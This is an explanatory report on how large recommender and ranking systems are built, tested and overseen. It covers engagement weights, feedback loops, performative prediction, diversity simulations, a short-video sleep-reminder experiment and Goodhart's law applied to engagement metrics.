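# Governance of large-scale recommender and ranking systems: feedback loops, proxy metrics and metric gaming

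## What do ranking systems optimise, and who oversees them?

A ranking system, or recommender system, is software that chooses and orders items for each user from a much larger pool. It fills social media feeds, orders search results, queues the next video and arranges products in online shops. Platforms rely on it because the pool is too large for anyone to browse. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, put uploads to YouTube at 500 hours of video a minute. The "Guess You Like" feed in the Chinese shopping app Taobao serves hundreds of millions of people a day, according to *Beyond Independent Predictions* (2026), a paper on a change to that feed's ranking model.

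One company usually runs many ranking systems side by side. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that make recommendations, including the homepage, search, autoplay and the Shorts section, and each has its own development team and objectives. The term "the algorithm" is therefore imprecise, and anyone inspecting a platform must first decide which of its systems to examine.

Most of these systems optimise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and industry veterans, traces this to advertising, since people who spend longer on a platform see more ads. Regulators now treat the design as a legal matter. In November 2026 the European Commission took the provisional view that TikTok's main feed breaks the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's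 2022 law on the duties of online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

### From a large pool to a short list

Moehring and colleagues divide the usual pipeline into four stages. Moderation removes items that violate the platform's rules. Candidate generation selects a manageable number of plausible items, and it must use little computation per item because the pool can contain billions. Ranking scores each candidate numerically. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, such as avoiding a run of near-identical posts, which might hold attention today but drive people away later.

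The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed. According to X (2026), the software first collects the user's recent activity and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. The first is a store of recent posts from followed accounts. The second is a search of posts from everyone else, in which one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for every post, and the system takes the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

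For each remaining post, a model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The system combines those probabilities into one score, lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

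Some companies merge these stages. *TubiFM* (2026) describes how the streaming service Tubi tested a single model in place of separate retrieval, filtering and ranking steps, then adopted it for search and for ordering the rows of titles on screen. *OneRanker* (2026) describes an advertising system that merges retrieval and pre-ranking but leaves the final ranking stage unchanged. Merging simplifies the engineering, but it probably makes inspection harder because there are fewer points at which someone can compare inputs with outputs.

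### The scoring formula

In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

An invented example shows how the weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. The model predicts that a certain user will like post A with probability 0.20, comment on it with probability 0.01 and share it with probability 0.005, so post A scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40. Post B is less likeable and more provocative. It scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.65 and ranks first. If the platform cuts the comment weight from 10 to 1, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.29, so A ranks first instead.

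| Invented post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score with comment weight 10 | Score with comment weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The order of the posts flips at a comment weight of about 1.7, even though the posts, the user and the accuracy of the model's predictions are unchanged. An experiment could show that a weight of 10 produces more comments, but somebody still has to decide whether more comments are worth having. In that sense the weights are a policy choice, even when an engineer sets them in a configuration file.

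The weights that platforms give to different kinds of engagement have varied widely. After Facebook added emoji reactions in 2016, it counted each one five times as heavily as a like. Meßmer and Degeling recount that critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users received less problematic content once Facebook backtracked. When Twitter (now X) released code in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found a set of weights in an accompanying file. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that these weights counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered as 75.

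X's 2026 documentation gives the formula but not the weights' values, although it discloses that blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Readers can tell whether each action raises or lowers a post's ranking, but not by how much, so they can't work out whether A or B would come first in the invented example.

Some systems have no fixed table of weights to disclose. Moehring and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network produces the score directly. Designers still make a policy choice when they assign a value to each kind of past behaviour in the training data. A short-video system in *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) computes new value weights for each user and request to balance app usage time and number of videos viewed. An inspector overseeing such a system would need the rule that generates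 the weights.

### Logging, retraining and launch tests

The platform logs how users respond to the feed and trains the next version of the model on those logs. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that the logs are skewed, because people can respond only to items they have seen, and items near the top get more attention whatever their merit.

Some platforms retrain their ranking models very often. Tubi retrains its ranker every day on recent behaviour, according to *TubiFM*. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day trial on 1% of a large platform's traffic. The new model and the live system both kept updating during the trial, so the comparison that justified the change was between two models that were not fixed.

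In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns some users to a new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares the results. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a seven-day test on 5% of traffic at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Every measure in the results was a form of engagement. Time spent in the app rose by 0.102% on the main app and 0.260% on its Lite version, while comments rose by 1.488% and 1.818% respectively. Engineers consider even such small gains worth having on a platform of that size.

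Taobao's test also used 5% of traffic and ran for 14 days. It included a guardrail metric, a measure that must not worsen beyond a set limit when a change launches. Clicks rose by 0.70% and commercial revenue by 3.67%. The guardrail, a 14-day "lifetime value" figure that tracks whether users stay, rose by 0.23%. *Beyond Independent Predictions* reports that the company then deployed the model fully, and presents the guardrail result as evidence that the long-term experience did not suffer. Two weeks of data is weak support for that conclusion, and people may also keep returning to a service they would rather use less.

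The metrics used to decide which changes launch deserve as much scrutiny as the weights in the ranking formula. If a company launches only changes that increase viewing time, it will end up with a system that increases viewing time, whatever formulas its engineers try. Pay and promotion reinforce this because, as Moehring and colleagues note, product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage.

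### Feedback loops, proxy metrics and metric gaming

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the behaviour or data that shape its later outputs. The logging and retraining just described form one such loop. Creators form another, because they watch what the feed promotes and make more of it.

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a platform optimises or reports in place of the outcome that matters. Engagement is the main one. A platform cannot directly observe whether an evening of videos was worth a person's time, so it measures how long they watched.

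Metric gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score stands for. Outsiders are usually suspected, such as sellers who use fake reviews or click farms, which simulate engagement for money, but platforms can do it too. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) extends the term to a company that manipulates the figures a regulator uses to judge its safety, arguing that a metric becomes a target as soon as someone uses it to pass judgement.

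These problems reinforce one another. The invented platform uses comments, with a weight of 10, as a proxy for interest. A creator notices that posts with a deliberate mistake attract hundreds of corrections, and starts adding mistakes to their own posts (gaming). The model learns from the logs that this creator's posts draw comments, and shows the posts to more people. Other creators copy the trick, so the next round of training data contains even more of it (the feedback loop). Comments per user go up, and the company counts that as success in its next A/B test.

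The mechanism is plausible. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators shifting towards emotionally charged or sensational formats because those earn engagement, and they explain that click farms exist because early engagement leads to promotion.

### Who can see what

Several groups are involved in running these systems or have a duty to monitor them, and some can see far more of the systems than others. The table covers the EU, where the DSA gives outsiders formal rights of access to the largest platforms.

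| Party | Role | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking teams | Build models, set weights, run launch tests | Code, weights, logs and test results |
| Integrity teams | Study and reduce risks to users inside the company | Internal data on harmful content and conduct |
| Creators and sellers | Supply the items | The reach of their own items and the responses to them |
| Users | Supply the behaviour | Their own feed and settings, and the main ranking parameters the platform must disclose |
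| Auditors | Check yearly whether the platform meets its legal duties | Internal documents and data, under a contract with the platform |
| Regulators | Enforce the law | Data they need to monitor compliance |
| Outside researchers | Study effects on people and society | Public data, plus data that vetted researchers obtain for work on systemic risks |

Systemic risks, in the last row, are the listed societal harms that the largest platforms must assess and reduce, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to minors' well-being.

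The ranking teams see the most, and the engagement figures measure their performance. The auditors are independent firms, but the platform commissions and pays them. Before the first audits, Meßmer and Degeling expected auditors to focus mainly on whether a company had carried out and documented its risk assessment, and less on whether the assessment was good. They distinguish this kind of audit, which they call a compliance audit, from an algorithm audit, which tests a hypothesis about how the system behaves.

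Researchers without a contract have the weakest position. They can create test accounts or ask volunteers to donate data, but *Agentic AI* (2026) observes that their work is severely limited where the ranking logic is proprietary and the platform decides what experiments outsiders may run. Published code offers limited help. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics noted that Twitter's 2023 release lacked key parameters and the data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* doubts that a later partial release brings clarity, partly because it leaves the role of X's AI model Grok in the feed unclear.

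### Why a single review goes out of date

A model that retrains daily goes through about thirty versions in a month. Platforms also adjust their ranking weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which notes that Twitter had already changed its published weights file once since releasing it. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised at the time to keep the code current, but Social Media Today reports that X never did. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes his new promise, made in January 2026, to publish the code every four weeks with notes on what had changed.

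Model design is speeding up. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that automates research on industrial recommenders. Over about 25 days, it completed 636 experiments that altered a model, and 560 of them beat the existing business baseline. These were offline results on stored data, so the number of changes that reached users was certainly much smaller. There were still far more candidates for launch than a yearly review could examine one by one. Even if a company froze its code, creators and users would still change their behaviour, and the same model would produce a different feed.

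Research-grade audits and operational oversight serve different purposes. A research-grade audit is an outside study designed to establish a system's effects to scientific standards. It might test whether a feed worsens teenagers' sleep, which would take a comparison group, careful measurement and probably many months. Operational oversight means routine, repeated checks on a live system's metrics, experiments and changes, with a set response when a limit is crossed. For example, the share of self-harm videos in minors' feeds might be checked every week, and the company required to reverse its latest change if the share has passed a threshold. An audit can come much closer to proof of harm than these weekly checks, which cannot prove that the videos harmed anyone, but the company may have replaced the system by the time the audit is published.

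Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, argues that the methods used in the Digital Services Act's yearly audits come from financial reporting and IT controls, and suit fairly static systems better than ones that interact with their users. The law also requires regular reports between audits. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) models this arrangement as a long series of rounds in which the company reports figures and the auditor picks which rounds to examine. A company in that position can adapt each report to the ones it has already submitted.

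## How do ranking systems distort the data they learn from?

A ranking model is retrained on logs of its own recommendations, so a wrong prediction about an item it never shows can persist through any number of retrainings.

The distortion builds up through three feedback loops, involving users' tastes, the popularity of items, and the people who make the items. A remedy for one loop may do nothing for another. For instance, a platform can correct its click counts, but that won't replace the videos that creators have stopped making.

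### The taste loop

De Pasquale and colleagues describe the taste loop with a single equation. A number x between 0 and 1 stands for a user's interest in a topic such as political news, and r stands for the content the platform recommends, on the same scale. After each recommendation, the user's interest moves a little towards what they have just seen:

new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

The constant α sets how strongly recommendations influence the user. A platform that optimizes for engagement sends r = 1 to users whose interest is above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else.

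If α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 move to 0.568 and 0.432 after one recommendation, and to about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten. They now appear in the log as people with opposite tastes, so the platform has reason to keep treating them differently. An analyst with only the recent data could not tell that they began almost alike.

De Pasquale and colleagues then let the platform recommend random content some of the time. They ran the simulation 200 times, each with 100 users over 30 steps. More random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. This trade-off depends on the assumption that people engage only with content they agree with, though the researchers concede that people also engage with posts that offend them. More basically, the equation's positive α assumes that feeds change people's tastes, so the model can show what would follow from that effect but can't test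 whether it exists.

The same loop can change who is left in the data. In another of their examples, a platform starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. Users in the smaller group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 50% in the larger group. Users who receive nothing leave, and newcomers tend to resemble the people already there. Over time, the smaller group can shrink to a small fraction of the users. Average satisfaction might rise because the poorly served users who left are no longer counted.

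### The popularity loop

Suppose items A and B both have a true click rate of 10%. By chance, A gets 800 of the first 1,000 impressions (showings of one item to one user) and B gets 200. A then gets 80 clicks and B gets 20. A model that learns from click counts treats A as four times as attractive and shows it more.

How many more impressions the leading item gets depends on the platform's allocation rule. If the platform allocates impressions in proportion to clicks, the split stays at 80–20 and the chance early lead becomes permanent. Ranking is usually more lopsided than that because the top positions get most of the attention. The table assumes that the platform allocates each round's 1,000 impressions in proportion to the square of the previous round's clicks.

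| Round | Impressions for A | Impressions for B | Expected clicks for A | Expected clicks for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 941 | 59 | 94 | 6 |
| 3 | 996 | 4 | 99.6 | 0.4 |

B has almost vanished by the third round, although users like it exactly as much as they did at the start.

Dividing clicks by impressions works well in round 1, where both items come out at 10%, but is much less reliable in round 3. With only four impressions, B has about a 66% chance of receiving no clicks, which would make its measured click rate zero and appear to justify dropping it. Platforms can reweight logged clicks to allow for how likely users were to see each item, but reweighting can't supply responses that nobody gave. To collect more responses, platforms have to show B to more people, which they do through exploration traffic, the small share of recommendations picked partly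 at random.

### The creator loop

In the creator loop, ranking changes which content gets made. For example, a feed of cookery videos might include both patient lessons and short stunts. If the stunts get more replays, the model ranks them higher and creators make more of them. A few months later, nine in ten new cookery videos might be stunts, and viewers who would have watched a lesson would rarely come across one. The logs would then record very little viewing of lessons, which the platform could easily misread as a lack of demand.

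Exploration traffic can't solve this problem, because the platform can't test videos that nobody has made. Newcomers might make them, but De Pasquale and colleagues point out that ranking systems favour creators who already draw engagement, which makes it harder for new ones to get noticed.

Researchers have modelled this loop less often than the other two. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) lists leaving out creators' behaviour as one of the common design choices that can obscure long-term effects.

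### Performative prediction

All three loops are cases of what Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes it is meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely.

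The formal version needs three pieces of notation. θ stands for the model's parameters. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once model θ is live. ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or prediction error, on a data point z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Performative risk instead measures each model on the data that the model itself brings about:

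PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_opt minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back:

θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

The formulas differ only in the data used to evaluate each candidate model. Optimality uses the data that the candidate would generate if deployed, whereas stability evaluates every candidate on the data generated by the live model.

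In a hypothetical example, a platform can run one of two models, Sport (which fills feeds with sport) or Mixed. Each cell gives a model's prediction error.

| Data the platform collects | Error of Sport | Error of Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| While Sport is live | 20% | 25% |
| While Mixed is live | 30% | 10% |

Sport is stable because engineers who retrain on its data find that it beats Mixed by 20% to 25%, so they keep it. Mixed is also stable, and it is optimal because its error would fall to 10% once users had adjusted to a mixed feed. Retraining alone will never move the platform from Sport to Mixed. Someone would have to run Mixed on real users long enough to change their behaviour.

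Optimality also has limited value. An optimal model predicts behaviour as well as any model could, and one way to achieve that is to make behaviour easier to predict. For example, a feed that narrowed everyone's viewing to a single programme would predict that viewing very accurately.

### When does retraining settle down?

Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and the model's influence on the data is small relative to how sharply the bowl curves. This is the standard result from Perdomo and colleagues and later work, as summarised in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). Hardt argues that the influence is often large in real settings, and works out what happens then.

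His example is watch time. Suppose that the average time people spend on a video is

watch time = s + β × p

p is the live model's prediction, and s is the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's appeal. β measures feedback, which arises because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predicted watch times, and prominence adds to viewing. If the platform retrains by minimising squared error, the next prediction equals s + βp. The stable prediction is s / (1 − β), and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point when β lies between −1 and 1.

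With s = 4 minutes and β = 0.5, a model that starts by predicting 4 minutes will predict 6 after one retraining, then 7, then 7.5, and settle at 8. People do watch for 8 minutes, but half of that time comes from the platform's promotion of the video. With β = 1.2, the predictions are 4, 8.8, 14.6, 21.5 and keep growing. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining settles whenever |β| < 1 + δ.

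The stable predictions are guaranteed to keep videos in order of underlying appeal only if β is the same for every video. In the cookery feed, for example, a lesson might have s = 6 and β = 0.2, while a stunt has s = 4 and β = 0.6, perhaps because people watch stunts on impulse whenever one appears. The stable predictions are then 7.5 minutes for the lesson and 10 for the stunt, so the stunt ranks first despite its weaker underlying appeal. Both predictions are exactly right, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

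In principle, a platform could measure this effect, since Hardt shows that two successive retrainings are enough to recover β. In the first example, the prediction rose by 2 minutes and then by 1, and the ratio of those steps gives β = 0.5. The method assumes that the feedback and the underlying appeal stay the same between retrainings, which will often be false on a live platform with new trends every week.

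### What simulations find

The homogenisation and drift results come from two early papers that shaped research on these loops. In Mariano and Frasca's summary, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) found that repeatedly training a system on logs it has influenced may reduce diversity and long-run usefulness. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that a system that maximises short-term engagement and explores too little may let preferences drift towards extreme content.

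Mariano and Frasca themselves treat drift as a design problem. Their imaginary platform earns a reward when recommendations match users' opinions. It pays penalties for polarisation, for pulling opinions away from where they would otherwise settle, and for pushing content too hard. If one leaves out a further penalty for mismatched recommendations and gives every user the same weights, their condition for a well-behaved solution becomes:

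polarisation penalty + drift penalty > (engagement weight)² / (4 × pushing penalty)

If a platform doubles the weight on engagement, it must therefore quadruple the polarisation and drift penalties to keep the guarantee. Without the guarantee, the policy that scores best on the platform's own formula may leave opinions unstable. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a small fixed penalty for polarisation offers little protection once engagement carries a heavy weight.

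More recent simulations start from real consumption data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people and retrained several recommenders as simulated purchases accumulated. It reported that the feedback loop made individuals' purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer items. Most of the added variety came from medium and heavy buyers, while light buyers' purchases barely changed.

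Four months later, largely the same team revised that account in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight recommenders on two datasets: Amazon purchases by 1,021 people, and listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained and tuned each recommender on six months of real data, then simulated 24 months of choices, retraining the model at the end of every month. They set the "adoption rate", which is how often users chose from the recommender's list of 20 items, to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%, and ran each combination five times. When users ignored the list, they picked from a mix of generally popular items (40%), items they had chosen before (40%) and items new to them (20%).

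The main measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. Similarity between two users was measured as the share of items both had consumed, out of all the items either had consumed.

| Outcome | Amazon purchases | Last.fm listening |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of total demand as adoption rises | Generally increases | Changes little, and for most models peaks at middling adoption |
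| Variety in each person's consumption over 24 months | Falls at every adoption rate | Falls at every adoption rate |
| Variety in each person's consumption at full adoption compared with none | Slightly greater for some models | Clearly greater for all models |
| Similarity between users at full adoption compared with none | More than doubles for three models | Rises by at most about 15%, and falls slightly for one model |

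Concentration was strongest on Amazon with SpectralCF, a recommender that looks for patterns across the whole network of users and items. The Gini coefficient for total demand rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In a sample of products, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular product, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, also spread some demand to less popular products.

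Whether users became more alike depended heavily on the recommender. On Amazon, three of the eight models (SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2) more than doubled the similarity between users. In accuracy tests before the simulation began, these three had recommended the smallest shares of the catalogue, between 2% and 7%, while the other five had covered between 39% and 71%. Eight models are too few to establish a rule, but catalogue coverage is easy to measure before launch, and here it could have been used to identify the models that later made users most alike.

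Individual users in the simulation ended up with more varied consumption when adoption of the recommender was high than when it was zero, especially on Last.fm. This comparison isolates the recommender's effect. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain is illusory because variety falls month after month at every adoption rate. But it falls even at a rate of zero, when users ignore the recommender and it can't be the cause. A likelier cause is the simulation's rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of the options from things a person has already bought or played.

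Even that gain may be smaller than it seems, because a Gini coefficient cannot distinguish the discovery of new artists from a more even spread of plays among familiar ones. On Last.fm, SpectralCF made individual listening more even, but people mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. SpectralCF brought the most popular artists no new listeners and did little for obscure ones.

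Simulations of this kind can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect, but not that it operates on any actual platform, or how strongly. Researchers have to specify how simulated users choose, and Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the choice rule significantly altered the predictions about diversity. In their own simulation, users never get bored and leave, and never spend more time than the original data recorded. The catalogue is fixed, so there are no creators to adapt. A finding that holds across all eight recommenders could still depend on the assumptions about users, which were the same for each.

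### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Live experiments avoid that weakness, although few have run long enough to observe a full feedback loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed an experiment that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which had more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds that urged viewers to go to bed. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for each of these users until that user had received one clip.

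The campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user receives in a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. The reminders were meant to reduce late-night use but increased it. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total time in the app was 2.18% higher.

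Total use stayed about 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign and its bonus ended, and then the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The bonus put a celebrity clip in front of them, they responded, and the system adjusted their later recommendations, making the feed more engaging at two in the morning. The celebrity content had been neglected like item B in the click example, but here the platform did show it.

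Changes in the feed fit this account. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the experiment received a larger share of exposure afterward, and the gains lasted. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5% relative to their original shares, while books fell by 2.4% and current affairs by 1.3%. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered, but this increase was spread across categories regardless of how closely they were tied to celebrity content. The authors take this as evidence that the system changed its recommendations, and that the clips were not simply acting as advertisements for celebrities.

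Nobody outside the platform observed the model updating, so the learning mechanism remains an inference. A week of later nights could instead have started a habit, and people who stay up later might watch more games and anime even if the model hadn't changed. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would not reshape exposure across 38 categories, which is reasonable but doesn't fully address a shift in viewing hours. They also expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are in that direction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

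The size of the effect is another reason for some caution. If the whole increase came from people who received a clip because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93% that week, after one video of under 30 seconds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their effects look unusually large compared with those of other platform experiments. The random assignment makes the overall increase credible, but it would be good to see another platform repeat the test.

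The experiment also illustrates a general problem with A/B tests. Both groups used a recommender that learned from everyone's behaviour. If treated users' behaviour raised the ranking of certain videos, the control group may have been shown those videos more often too, which would shrink the measured difference. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. This spillover was probably modest because only 10% of users were in the treatment group, but it would be larger in a test that gives half of all users the new version.

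### Do these loops create echo chambers?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines an echo chamber as what forms when a system repeatedly recommends content that represents a single agreeable view and so entrenches the user's opinions. Its review of earlier research lists randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, then lists studies that found the opposite. A 2024 paper by Hosseinmardi and colleagues appears on both lists. Systematic reviews published in 2017 and 2021 reached no definite conclusion. Barlacchi and colleagues describe a similar split among large studies, some of which detected no short-term effect on political attitudes.

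Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating different claims as one. The taste equation predicts that users will move apart, towards 0 or 1, while the Amazon simulation predicts that they will grow more alike and buy the same coffee. Both involve feedback and reduce some kind of diversity, but evidence that a shop's recommendations concentrate sales doesn't show that a news feed divides the public.

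In the sleep-reminder experiment, games gained more than any other category, rising from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%. A shift of that size can matter commercially across hundreds of millions of people, but no individual would notice it, and the rest of the feed stayed largely the same. The shift came from one extra clip, so the experiment cannot rule out larger changes over years of use.

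De Pasquale and colleagues note that friends and communities, not only recommendations, shape opinions, and that a more varied feed may do little for people who talk mainly to others like themselves. This is also a reason not to blame the feed for every echo chamber. To show that ranking creates one, a study would have to separate the effect of ranking from that of people's existing social ties, which the simulations that model each user in isolation leave out.

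## Why do engagement metrics miss what people value?

Even if a platform corrected its logs for every feedback loop, it would learn only what people did, and would have no direct measure of whether they were glad afterwards that they did it.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People now mostly quote a looser version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, but this doesn't explain why it happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. One is adversarial, meaning that someone games the metric, but the other three can ruin a metric even when everyone on the platform is honest.

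### How an honest metric goes wrong

Every score contains some error, so picking the highest scores also means picking large errors. Suppose a video's worth and the error in its score are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Videos that score 40 points above the mean will then average only 20 points above it in worth. The other 20 points come from error, perhaps because some viewers left the videos running while they made dinner.

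When errors in the score follow a bell curve, the damage is mild because a higher score still means a better video on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the damage is worse when very large errors are more common than equally large differences in worth. A higher score can then go with lower worth among the top-scoring items. For example, if 100 videos out of a million happen to sit at the end of playlists that people fall asleep to, each collects hours of extra viewing regardless of quality. If no other video collects as much, those 100 will take the top 100 places, but on average they will be no better than videos picked at random. Extreme scores matter a great deal in ranking systems because these systems pick a few items from an enormous pool.

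A correlation can also fail beyond the range where it was measured. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. In a feed, posts with 20 comments may well be more interesting than posts with two. A team that learns this from ordinary posts and then ranks by comments will promote posts with 5,000, many of which may be arguments.

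In the causal version, a platform raises a metric that correlates with value but doesn't cause it. For example, people who like a creator tend to watch several of their videos in a row. If the platform ranks by videos watched in a row, it will favour stories cut into five parts, which people sit through to find out the ending. This increases consecutive viewing without making people like the creator more.

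These problems need different remedies. More data per video would reduce the noise, and a cap on how many comments count would keep the ranking closer to the range where the correlation held. The platform needs a different measure to deal with the five-part stories.

### The guest and the bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that tries to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

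Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who goes through items one at a time and has two selves. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call moreishness. If it does, the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to continue. The considered self gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

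A visit therefore has a worthwhile part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a part in which the user has had enough but keeps going on impulse, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. Adding them up gives:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative. The table shows some cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

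| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.909 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Not moreish, but worthwhile for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of 20 items, but one is worth 20 to the user and the other is worth nothing. The platform can't use session length alone to tell which one it is running. The table also reproduces a familiar pattern, in which someone uses a service more and more and then suddenly deletes their account. The platform would see a series of launches that seemed successful, followed by a loss it couldn't explain.

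Moreishness can be good for the user. Suppose that more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v rises from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The net value to the user then rises with engagement until p is about 0.68 and visits are about 12 items long. A platform that maximises visit length will push p on to about 0.95 and visits to nearly 30 items, by which point that value has fallen back to zero.

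Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed would make the same mistake if it had only the same data, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed. Much academic work also treats behaviour as the truth about preferences, and in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) criticise recommender researchers for still doing this.

The model is theoretical and assumes that users can judge in advance what a visit is worth to them. People who misjudge this could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off. The model also treats the preferences people hold on reflection as their real ones. This is a value judgement, and someone who plans to watch lectures but happily watches dog videos instead might disagree with it.

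### YouTube: clicks, minutes, stars

YouTube has publicly explained each change to its main measure. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), the company admitted that it had recommended videos based on how many clicks they got, and compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it. It announced that it would give more weight to time watched.

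Views, the old measure, fell by 20% immediately after the change, according to YouTube's 2021 history of its recommendations, written by its vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow. In a 2012 post, YouTube explained that it was favouring videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. If viewers were watching more, the company wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier". Kleinberg and colleagues dispute this inference. YouTube also had a commercial reason to make it, as the same post mentions more opportunities for revenue.

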